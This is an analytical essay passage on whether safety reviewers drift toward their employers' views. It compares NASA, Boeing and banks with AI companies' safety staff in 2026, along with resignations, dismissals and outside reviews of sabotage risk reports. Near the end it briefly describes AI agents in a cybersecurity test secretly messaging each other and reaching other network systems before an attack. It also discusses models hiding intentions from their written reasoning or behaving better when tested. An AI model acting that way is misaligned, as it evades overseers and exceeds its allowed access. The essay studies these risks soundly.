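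Normalisation of deviance only partly overlaps with belief drift. The booster engineers changed their beliefs in response to evidence, including test results, calculations and safe landings, but they analysed it badly. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers plotted the damage against temperature for every launch and found the link that the specialists had missed. Vaughan also argues that engineers' training prepares them to adopt their employers' beliefs and expect compromises between cost and safety. If so, some of the agreement at NASA began before the engineers were hired, and selection may explain part of it.

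In her account, the safety reviewers did not intervene because they depended on the booster team for information. This explanation does not require their attitudes to have changed. At the lowest level of review, engineers argued all day over thick packs of charts, but by the top level the material had been cut to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes. Reviewers could challenge only what the team presented, and the team presented figures that supported flying. A reviewer at an AI company who relies on the developers' summary of their own tests could be misled in the same way, even if the reviewer's judgement is independent.

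### The same weakness at the time of Columbia

NASA created a new safety office at headquarters within months of the accident. On 1 February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth, again killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had fallen from its fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the investigators had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation but found one that still depended on the shuttle programme.

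The Rogers Commission had wanted the new office to have direct authority over safety throughout NASA, but it mostly set policy and gave advice. Safety offices at the space centres still got most of their money from the programmes they checked. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised this arrangement, but NASA never centralised the funding. The board wrote that programme managers, who "bought" safety services from the centres, sustained "the very livelihoods" of the people overseeing them. One official at Johnson represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

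While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the evidence the pictures could have given. Several engineers shared their worries by email, but the messages never reached the managers in charge of the mission. Safety staff were present in all the main groups discussing the foam strike and were "largely silent". The accident investigation board blamed their silence on a lack of resources and of technical capacity independent of the programme. It also warned that quality inspectors placed in the division that prepared the shuttle could become too "familiar" with the work they checked. That would be close to belief drift, but the board gave no evidence that it had happened.

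Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures* (2006) compares the Challenger and Columbia accidents. She found no trail of worried memos about foam from the years before Columbia like the one about O-rings before Challenger, which suggests that people were sincerely untroubled by foam. But they had hardly been alarmed to start with. NASA had planned for damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles since the design stage, so it treated foam strikes as a maintenance problem from the first flight. Vaughan had also worked for the Columbia board and written much of the chapter in its report that compares the accidents, so her agreement with the board is not independent confirmation.

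The board's main remedy was a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs. Only this authority would be able to waive technical standards, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. Before Challenger, the team responsible for the boosters had largely decided this for its own hardware. In 2003 NASA set up an independent engineering centre that could run its own tests, and it later gave engineers outside the shuttle programme authority over the programme's technical standards. According to BTW Media, an independent group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before flights resumed in July 2005. On the first of those flights, another large piece of foam broke off a different part of the tank.

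NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both opposed the next launch, in 2006, because of the foam. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not fight his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle returned safely, but that is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since earlier shuttles had also returned safely with damaged O-rings before Challenger was lost. But this time the safety officer took part in the decision and his objection was on record, so outsiders could tell that he had been overruled, not persuaded.

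### Boeing's delegated certifiers

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before it can carry passengers. The agency has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it lets large manufacturers do much of the checking through a unit of their own employees. At Boeing, the members of this unit, called authorised representatives, decide on the FAA's behalf whether a part or system meets the rules. Boeing pays them, and many also work on the aircraft they certify.

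Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the double role of the authorised representatives, or "conflicted representation", among the committee's five main themes.

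The committee's staff found several cases in which representatives had not given the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and the company made no adequate change to the design. She had evidently not adopted the company's view, at least at first, but it is unclear from the published account whether she was reluctant to go outside the company or came to accept its answer. At the FAA, managers overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

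Boeing had surveyed its representatives in 2016, and a whistleblower gave the results to the committee. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2021, the FAA interviewed 32 representatives, and about a third described pressure or other obstacles to working openly with the agency. This group was much smaller than the one Boeing surveyed, and too small to show whether conditions had improved.

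These surveys are good evidence of the conditions for self-censorship, but they can't measure belief drift. A certifier who had come to agree with her managers would be among the 61% who reported no pressure, along with colleagues whose managers had left them alone. An AI company that asked its reviewers only whether they felt free to object would have the same difficulty interpreting a yes.

Some of the failure had nothing to do with what the certifiers believed. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing withheld this from the FAA, as the rules allowed. Because both Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the aircraft complied with the regulations, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded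 that the regulations were "fundamentally flawed". Its report, written by Democratic staff, attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. That is the staff's judgement of the agency, not a finding about what individual certifiers believed.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve individual representatives, lets them speak to the agency directly, and allows penalties for managers who interfere with their work. In 2024 an expert panel appointed under that law found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for interference, though managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in September 2025 it allowed the company to resume issuing some of them.

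### Risk managers at banks

Accident reports describe only the organisations where something went wrong. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) compared large American banking groups from 1995 to 2010, including many that came through the financial crisis fairly well, to test whether banks took less extreme risk when the staff who checked it were stronger and more independent.

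They measured this with an index of six items. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the directors' risk committee included an independent member with banking experience and whether it met more often than similar committees elsewhere. They combined the six into one score using principal component analysis, which weights the items to capture as much of their shared variation as possible.

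Extreme risk here means the average return on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about a dozen days. During the crisis, banks that had scored higher before it had smaller losses on such days, fewer bad loans and better profits. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower extreme risk in the next.

A cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, without either causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this problem by comparing each bank with itself in different years, which removes the effect of lasting differences in caution between banks. This method can't remove the effect of a new chief executive who promotes the risk officer and cuts risky lending at the same time. The result therefore makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that a risk officer's authority affects how much risk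 a bank takes.

The index also measures a risk officer's standing in the bank, not her beliefs. The study still gives some evidence that the most senior and best-paid risk officers had not widely adopted the traders' outlook, because we would not expect their banks to have done better if these officers had. But a bank could score highly even if its risk officer sincerely saw no danger in its mortgages.

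### How AI companies differ

NASA's engineers could at least measure how far they had moved from the original standard. The design required that no gas reach the seals, and the engineers recorded each exception they later accepted, with a measurement in inches. AI companies have few such standards. There is no accepted limit on how much a model may help a novice with dangerous biology, and a company can rewrite its safety framework when a new model makes the old thresholds awkward. If reviewers gradually become more tolerant, neither they nor anyone else may notice, because there may be no fixed standard to measure the change against.

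Reviewers of AI models also have less time. Boeing spent more than five years developing the 737 MAX before the FAA certified it, whereas an AI model may be released only weeks after its training ends. The shuttle flew about five times a year with much the same booster joint, so evidence about that joint accumulated even though nobody analysed it properly. An AI company can release several models in a year, and each may behave so differently from the last that the earlier results are a poor guide.

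Many AI safety researchers also joined their companies because they thought the technology might be catastrophic, and few booster engineers chose their work for that kind of reason. The AI researchers may be quicker to object than NASA's engineers were, and less willing to treat a near miss as routine. Many of them wrote publicly about their fears before they were hired, so we can compare what they believed then with what they say now. That kind of record was missing for the safety director at Johnson.

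## What do the statements and departures of AI safety staff show?

In 2026 several senior safety staff at AI companies wrote in public that the technology might kill everyone. This is good evidence against the simplest version of belief drift, in which working at an AI company gradually makes reviewers stop believing in the danger. But a reviewer could still believe in the danger and adopt her employer's view of what to do about it, and the statements and departures of 2026 contain some signs of that.

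### Alarm among serving staff

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who then led Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human) and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote in his own thread that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He said he was speaking only for himself.

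In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher who replied put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of it. Hubinger's figure is higher and covers only ten years, but the comparison is rough. The survey is four years old and polled machine-learning researchers in general, so we can't use it to tell whether safety staff at one company are more worried than similar people at another company or at a university.

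Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan would be hard to explain as advertising, which is how some critics treat talk of extinction because it implies that the product is very powerful. The company had also filed for a stock-market listing three months earlier, which makes that explanation less likely. Joe Benton, whom Hubinger managed until late August, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that Hubinger believes the figure he gave and was working on these problems long before there was money in them.

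In July, many more employees (1,324, according to Willison) signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. Some of the signatories check models for a living. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned models at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with new releases. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace had shocked him even after three years of evaluating what models can do. Rahtz, at least, unlike the biologist, has not grown calmer with time in the job.

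Signing the letter was hardly an act of dissent, though, since Anthropic's chief executive signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Even so, some employees seem to have thought signing was risky. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made on the day of publication, in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

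In the same copy, 533 signatories are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Google and Meta employ far more people than Anthropic does, so Anthropic's staff were much more likely to sign. This is the nearest thing to a comparison of opinion by employer, but a poor one, because the difference could have several causes. Worried people may prefer to work at Anthropic, staff may become more worried once they are there, or they may just find it easier to sign something their chief executive has signed.

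The alarm at Anthropic is also weaker evidence against belief drift than it seems. Anthropic's leaders say that AI is extremely dangerous, so a recruit who arrived fairly relaxed and absorbed the company's outlook would become more worried. That could explain the pattern Marks describes, but so could the company promoting people who take the danger seriously, or senior staff seeing more alarming evidence.

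Hubinger's figure also does not show whether he has changed his mind, because we would need to compare it with what he believed when he joined. The statements make it unlikely that Anthropic's safety staff have come to think AI is harmless, but they provide little evidence about whether the same people have become more lenient in judging a particular model.

### Believing in the danger and believing in the company

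Hubinger and Marks were responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after a total of three years there and at OpenAI. He thought staff at the two companies were making different mistakes. In his resignation post, which CTech quotes, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

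If Coxon is right, Anthropic's staff hold two beliefs that are easy to confuse. One is an estimate of how dangerous the technology is, and the other is a strategic belief that the world is safer if their company keeps competing to build it. Someone can form the first belief on her own and get the second from her employer.

Someone can hold the strategic belief and still think AI is very dangerous. Suppose an employee thinks the chance of catastrophe is 15% if her company keeps building and 17% if it stops and leaves the field to its rivals. By her own estimates, she should want it to continue. But if she has slightly overestimated how reckless the rivals would be, and the second figure should be 14%, her company is making the world more dangerous by continuing. She could be sincerely alarmed about AI and still not notice the mistake.

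Nobody can check that second figure, because nobody can observe what would happen if the company stopped. Kunda's review suggests that people's wishes affect their conclusions most when the evidence is this ambiguous. An employee also has more reason to want the strategic belief to be true. She can think that AI is terrifying and keep her job with a clear conscience, as long as she also thinks her company's work makes things better. If she stops believing that, she may feel she has to leave.

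The strategic belief can also affect a reviewer's decisions about particular models. A reviewer who believes that her company's rivals are worse is likely to be persuaded by a risk report that relies on marginal risk. She could therefore approve a model that she still thinks is dangerous.

Several insiders agree that the strategic belief is common. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Benton says many safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place. Coxon suggested that the belief was partly a rationalisation. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead.

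It is much harder to tell how people came to hold the belief. Anthropic justifies its existence largely by the need for a responsible company at the frontier, so anyone who rejects that belief is unlikely to apply. Selection could therefore explain most of the agreement. The belief may also be correct. Coxon's comparison is one man's impression, and he spent only four months at Anthropic, training models rather than working on the safety staff.

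The July letter can't settle this either, because it includes part of the same reasoning. It describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which a critic of the companies and a loyal employee could both accept. Hubinger and Coxon both signed it and broadly agree about the danger, but Hubinger thinks Anthropic is trying its best and has stayed, while Coxon called neither company responsible and left the industry.

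### Departures from 2024 to 2026

People left AI companies over safety well before Coxon did. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in spring 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. In May, Jan Leike resigned as joint head of the OpenAI team responsible for controlling superintelligence. He said the company had put products ahead of safety, and he soon joined Anthropic. A few weeks later, as VentureBeat reported, current and former employees of the leading companies published a letter demanding the right to warn the public about AI.

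OpenAI also dismissed a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, that spring. Aschenbrenner says, in an account relayed by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, that he had refused to sign a staff letter calling for the board to resign and had written a memo criticising the company's security. In October Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for highly capable AI, left after six years as the company disbanded his team.

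The next departures had less in common. In January 2025 Steven Adler, who had recently left OpenAI after several years of safety work, said the pace of development terrified him. That spring Joaquin Quiñonero Candela revealed that he had stepped down as head of OpenAI's team on catastrophic risks. He stayed at the company as an intern and said he was glad to be writing code again. He didn't describe the move as a protest, though outsiders could easily see it as one.

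In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned to study poetry. He wrote that the world was in peril, and that he had seen in himself and in the company how hard it is to let values govern actions. His account is unusual because most people who leave describe the pressure on their colleagues, not its effect on themselves. But he seems to have meant that people sometimes act against their values, not that they lose them. In the same week Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

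Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September. Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI, and Coxon's post prompted him to explain why. He thought that competition pushed every leading company to invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic had been partly lucky not to have an incident as bad as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. He was also pessimistic about slowing AI down while nobody outside the companies could see what they were doing. In October David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, said that he had quit over safety and that the company's "culture is broken", as Simon (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

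### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's outside investigators. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". The company said that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information.

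The researchers gave their side in an open letter on 8 October and in posts on X. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Balesni had removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept his managers informed.

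Wang's case concerned an executive's email account. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three also deny leaking information to the press about new kinds of model that would be harder to monitor.

OpenAI disputes their account. It told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that each of the three had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader said that OpenAI strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published details of the violations, so outsiders can't tell whether it enforced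 a reasonable rule or used one as a pretext.

Whichever account is true, OpenAI lost three reviewers with unusually strong outside ties. Balesni had helped to found Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model of how opinions spread, people with an anchor outside the group move less towards the majority. If the remaining staff conclude that contact with outside experts is risky, they may also lose some of this protection against adopting the majority's views. The three researchers say that former colleagues are already afraid to speak. At first those colleagues would only be censoring themselves, but reviewers who talk only to each other could later find it harder to notice their views shifting.

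The letter also illustrates how identifying with a company differs from agreeing with it. The three wrote that OpenAI was much more than a job to them and that its mission had been central to their lives. They said they were proud of the open culture they had known there and wanted the company to keep it. They resemble the loyal but strict internal auditors whom Stefaniak and colleagues studied.

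### What a departure can show

A safety researcher who resigns in protest does not fully accept the company's view when she leaves, but working there may still have influenced her. She may have accepted much of that view for years before something, such as the Hugging Face attack, changed her mind. Coxon's resignation is even weaker evidence about internal reviewers, because he had never been one.

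It is also hard to learn much from the number of departures, because nobody publishes how many safety staff leave each year, how many stay, or how many leave over safety. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, but Fortune (2026) points out that more senior people had issued similar warnings at least four times since 2023. The attention he received is not a sign that more of his colleagues had come to agree with him.

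Departures can also leave a team with nobody likely to object, as in the hypothetical team of ten. Several brave resignations could therefore be a reason to trust a company's remaining reviewers less, even if those reviewers' beliefs haven't changed.

People who move between companies can have a similar effect. Leike, for example, was a worried researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic. If enough worried researchers did the same, the two staffs would come to differ in much the way Coxon described, even if neither company influenced anyone's beliefs. But people also move the other way; Korbak had worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI.

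People who leave also have their own motives. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and had presumably already earned their shares. Acting on one's conscience is easier after becoming rich, so some people who stay may be just as worried but less able to afford to leave. Coxon left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, which makes his sincerity easier to believe. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too.

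A new job can affect what people say about their old one. Benton argues that the world needs independent checks on AI companies, and he has joined METR, which provides them. He may well have joined because he already believed this, but he now has an interest in other people believing it. People can also adjust their beliefs to justify leaving a prestigious job, just as they can to justify staying in one.

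Former staff are probably most useful for telling us whether their old colleagues say what they think. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers sound more measured in public than in private, and Benton described many of his former colleagues as terrified. A former OpenAI researcher recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly while he worked there, even when he hardly cared whether he kept the job. Their accounts suggest that when a company's staff sound calm about AI, self-censorship is often a better explanation than belief drift.

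### Whether to join

People deciding whether to work at these companies have also thought about belief drift. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher known for writing about catastrophic risk from AI, joined Anthropic in late 2025 to work on the character of its models. He already believed that AI had a substantial chance of destroying humanity's future. When a critic asked how he could take shares in a company whose models he would help to assess, he agreed that the conflict of interest was real and could bias him. He decided to accept them for now and keep the question under review.

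An Anthropic employee who joined that discussion said that his shares had very little effect on his judgement, and that people's social and professional surroundings distort their judgement far more than money does. He listed some of the pressures on himself, including a secure, high-status job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. These pressures closely resemble the channels of cultural capture that Kwak described among bank regulators. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, so his confidence about the shares proved little. The same objection applies to his confidence about the other pressures, although he had tried to identify them.

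Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has given the most direct testimony of something like belief drift. He wrote that the way safety researchers at AI companies form their beliefs is extremely distorted, and that people should count this as a drawback when deciding where to work. In his experience, researchers there have little incentive to ask how a method that works now might eventually fail. He says they come to overrate what insiders know, dismiss work done elsewhere, and believe that it is good for their company to go faster and win. He considers this last belief an especially serious problem at Anthropic. As an OpenAI employee he sees Anthropic from outside, but his description matches Coxon's.

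Gao proposed testing for bias by looking at what typical company staff get wrong about the future. He said they often underestimate both how fast AI will improve and how alarming its failures will be. If their errors mostly favour the company, that would be evidence of bias. Someone fairly objected that many people who have never worked at an AI company also underestimate how fast AI will improve. Gao's test would need to compare staff with outsiders before it could show that the job caused the errors.

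In the same discussion, someone quoted a warning to Henry Kissinger from Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg said that people who gain access to secret information soon start to regard everyone without it as a fool. After two or three years they learn how limited and misleading the secrets can be, but by then they have stopped listening to outsiders, because they keep wondering what those people would say if they knew the secrets too. Gao said this matched his experience, but that most employees of AI companies have not yet been there for two or three years. If he is right, most of them have had time to become overconfident but not to learn the limits of their inside information.

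Real learning could turn into belief drift in this way. A reviewer correctly notices that she knows things outsiders don't, and then stops taking their arguments seriously even when the arguments don't depend on what she knows. Gao also believes that the online community where many of the companies' critics gather has distortions in roughly the opposite direction, though he considers it much closer to the truth. He advises spending time in both places and trying to correct for the distortions of each.

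Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has argued that safety researchers should not accept jobs in which they can't say publicly that the race is insane. He fears that cheerful experts at the companies reassure politicians who would otherwise be alarmed. If a company won't let its researchers speak plainly, he thinks they should leave and explain why.

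Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that he could do more good by influencing the company from inside. He said that employees need permission to give interviews and that he is careful with his more provocative opinions in them. He regretted that listeners might draw the wrong conclusions about his beliefs, but he thought the restraint was worthwhile. He also worried that senior managers would see outspoken safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. Someone judging Nanda's beliefs from his interviews could mistake this restraint for belief drift.

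Nanda said he would be shocked if even 50 employees of AI companies publicly asked for everyone, including their own employers, to shut down. The July letter, which called only for tools that would make slowing down possible, attracted more than 1,300 signatures, including his. Many of the signatories had probably been worried for some time and signed once the Hugging Face attack and the support of senior colleagues made it easier to say so.

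### When the company moves towards its staff

Staff and employers can also come to agree because the employer changes its position. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had long favoured rapid development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack he said it might be necessary to pace AI to give society time to adapt. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

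Safety staff may have contributed to this change. Korbak and colleagues write that Wang coined the term "pacing", which then appeared in the title of the July letter. If so, the company's leaders were using a safety researcher's term within months. The organisations in March's simulation improve in the same way. OpenAI dismissed Wang about two months after the letter.

The attack may have persuaded the leaders more than anything their staff said. Altman described it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Managers and reviewers who saw the same alarming evidence could both have become more worried without influencing each other. A survey could then find their views growing closer even though no belief drift had occurred.

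It is also unclear how much the leaders' change of view affects what their companies do. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack. But it told reporters that on 28 August, a month after its chief scientist signed the letter, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Its leaders may have meant what they said about pacing but still believed that OpenAI could not risk slowing down alone.

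## How could drift be measured, and how do inside and outside judgements compare?

Public statements show what safety staff believe when they write them. Measuring drift would require following the same people's judgements for years or comparing them with something that stays fixed. Researchers could track private forecasts, ask newcomers to reassess old decisions, give outsiders the same evidence as insiders, or study how written safety rules change. Companies have published material only for the last two methods. In that material, outsiders mostly agree with insiders about how dangerous current models are but find the insiders' arguments less convincing.

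### Forecasts from the first day

An outside body could ask all recruits, before their first day, to estimate how likely certain events are, such as the company disclosing within a year that one of its models broke into someone else's systems, or outside testers defeating a new model's safeguards within a month of its release. It would ask them similar questions every six months, even if they left the company, and never show the company their answers. Keeping the answers private would remove most of the reason for self-censorship, and following the same people would rule out the possibility that the answers changed only because of who joined or left.

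Her forecasts might still fall because everyone had learned that AI was safer than they feared. The same questions should therefore go to a comparison group, such as people who turned down a job offer from the company. If $\bar p$ is a group's average forecast, the change that needs explaining is

$$\text{gap} = (\bar p_{\text{staff, later}} - \bar p_{\text{staff, start}}) - (\bar p_{\text{outsiders, later}} - \bar p_{\text{outsiders, start}})$$

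Suppose the staff's average forecast falls from 30% to 12% in three years, while the outsiders' falls from 30% to 22%. The difference between the two changes is $-18 - (-8) = -10$ points. Either the staff know something the outsiders don't, or their beliefs have drifted. Checking the later forecasts against what happens helps to decide which. If about 12% of the events happen, the staff had learned something, but if about 22% happen, they had become too relaxed.

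This takes many questions. With 50 unrelated events, luck alone would typically move the observed rate by about five points in either direction, too much to distinguish 12% from 22% with confidence. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, and a reviewer who is accurate about break-ins could still be wrong about catastrophes.

Anthropic has done something a little like this, though only once and not in private. In early 2026 it asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR, the independent organisation that Benton later joined, criticised the survey in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought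 it was 45%. Anthropic also told staff on the form that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 gave a higher answer. Anthropic sent follow-up messages to the employees whose answers implied more risk, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never answered that question directly. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Still, checking only the unwelcome answers is the uneven scrutiny typical of motivated reasoning. METR recommended neutral wording and letting people give any percentage. Following up a random sample of answers, high and low, would also help.

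### Judging old decisions again

Newcomers could read the files behind past decisions without being told the verdicts or what happened next. If several of them read both of the biologist's files in random order and found the later one no more reassuring than the earlier one, the evidence in the files could not explain why she refused one model and approved the other. Her experience might still justify the change. The newcomers should come from outside the company's usual pool of recruits, since people who share its outlook would tend to approve what it approved.

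One decision from the summer of 2026 would suit this test. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI describes a security alert on 27 June, eleven days before the attack began. Staff traced the alert to AI agents in a cybersecurity test. The agents were leaving each other messages in an internal software store and using the store to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the cybersecurity test. Another team had noticed similar behaviour in late May.

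OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Anyone who knows about the attack will find the alert alarming, so the file would have to be disguised for security experts elsewhere to judge it fairly. If most of them would have stopped the test, OpenAI's staff may have become used to strange behaviour, as NASA's engineers did with damaged seals. If most would also have let it run, the decision was probably an ordinary mistake.

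### Anthropic's 2025 report and its two reviews

Giving outsiders the insiders' evidence tests whether that evidence is enough to explain the insiders' view. For example, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report for Anthropic's in-house stress-testing team, and METR reviewed it from outside. Both teams could read the passages that the company removed from the public version.

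The in-house reviewers and METR both accepted the conclusion about the level of risk, but had doubts about some of the evidence and arguments. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a member of the Anthropic team says the in-house reviewers "disagreed on some of our framings but agreed with the conclusion". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates 16 of the report's claims. METR fully agreed with 14, including all nine about particular routes to disaster, such as the model corrupting its successors' training data.

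METR mostly agreed that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. But it thought the model could have learned to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning, as if by instinct, and that Anthropic's tests might then miss them. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

This is some evidence against belief drift. If working at Anthropic had badly distorted its staff's view of this model, METR would probably have rated the risk higher than the staff did. But METR had read a draft of the in-house review, which may have influenced its answer. "Very low" is also vague, and Anthropic's team said it could not agree on a precise probability. One reader might take the phrase to mean one in a thousand and another one in a hundred thousand, so two reviews could both say "very low" while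 their estimates differed a hundredfold.

The final documents also make Anthropic and METR seem to agree more than they did at first. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three and nine. Much of the difference came from Anthropic improving its report.

In one case, Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave its real reasons out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The error favoured the company, but a single error can't show that its staff are biased in its favour.

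### Reviews of a more capable model

METR later reviewed two of Anthropic's assessments of Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how far METR agreed with the claims it picked out in each review.

| Subject and date of METR's review | Agreed | Mostly agreed | Uncertain | METR's view of the main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4, October 2025 | 14 | 2 | 0 | Agreed, and found the evidence sufficient |
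| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 9 | 5 | 1 | Agreed, partly because weeks of public use had gone well |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6, May 2026 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |

In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR's main worry was that the model might realise when it was being tested and so behave better. It was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. On automated research, METR (2026) wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own testing and because, after months of public use, nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research.

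Anthropic's staff had reached the same conclusion before most of that public experience existed, so they were satisfied with less evidence than METR was. Belief drift would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because the staff used the model every day, or because authors generally find their own arguments more convincing than their critics do. Events have so far supported the staff's conclusion. The growing disagreement about the arguments may simply mean that it is harder to show that more capable models are safe.

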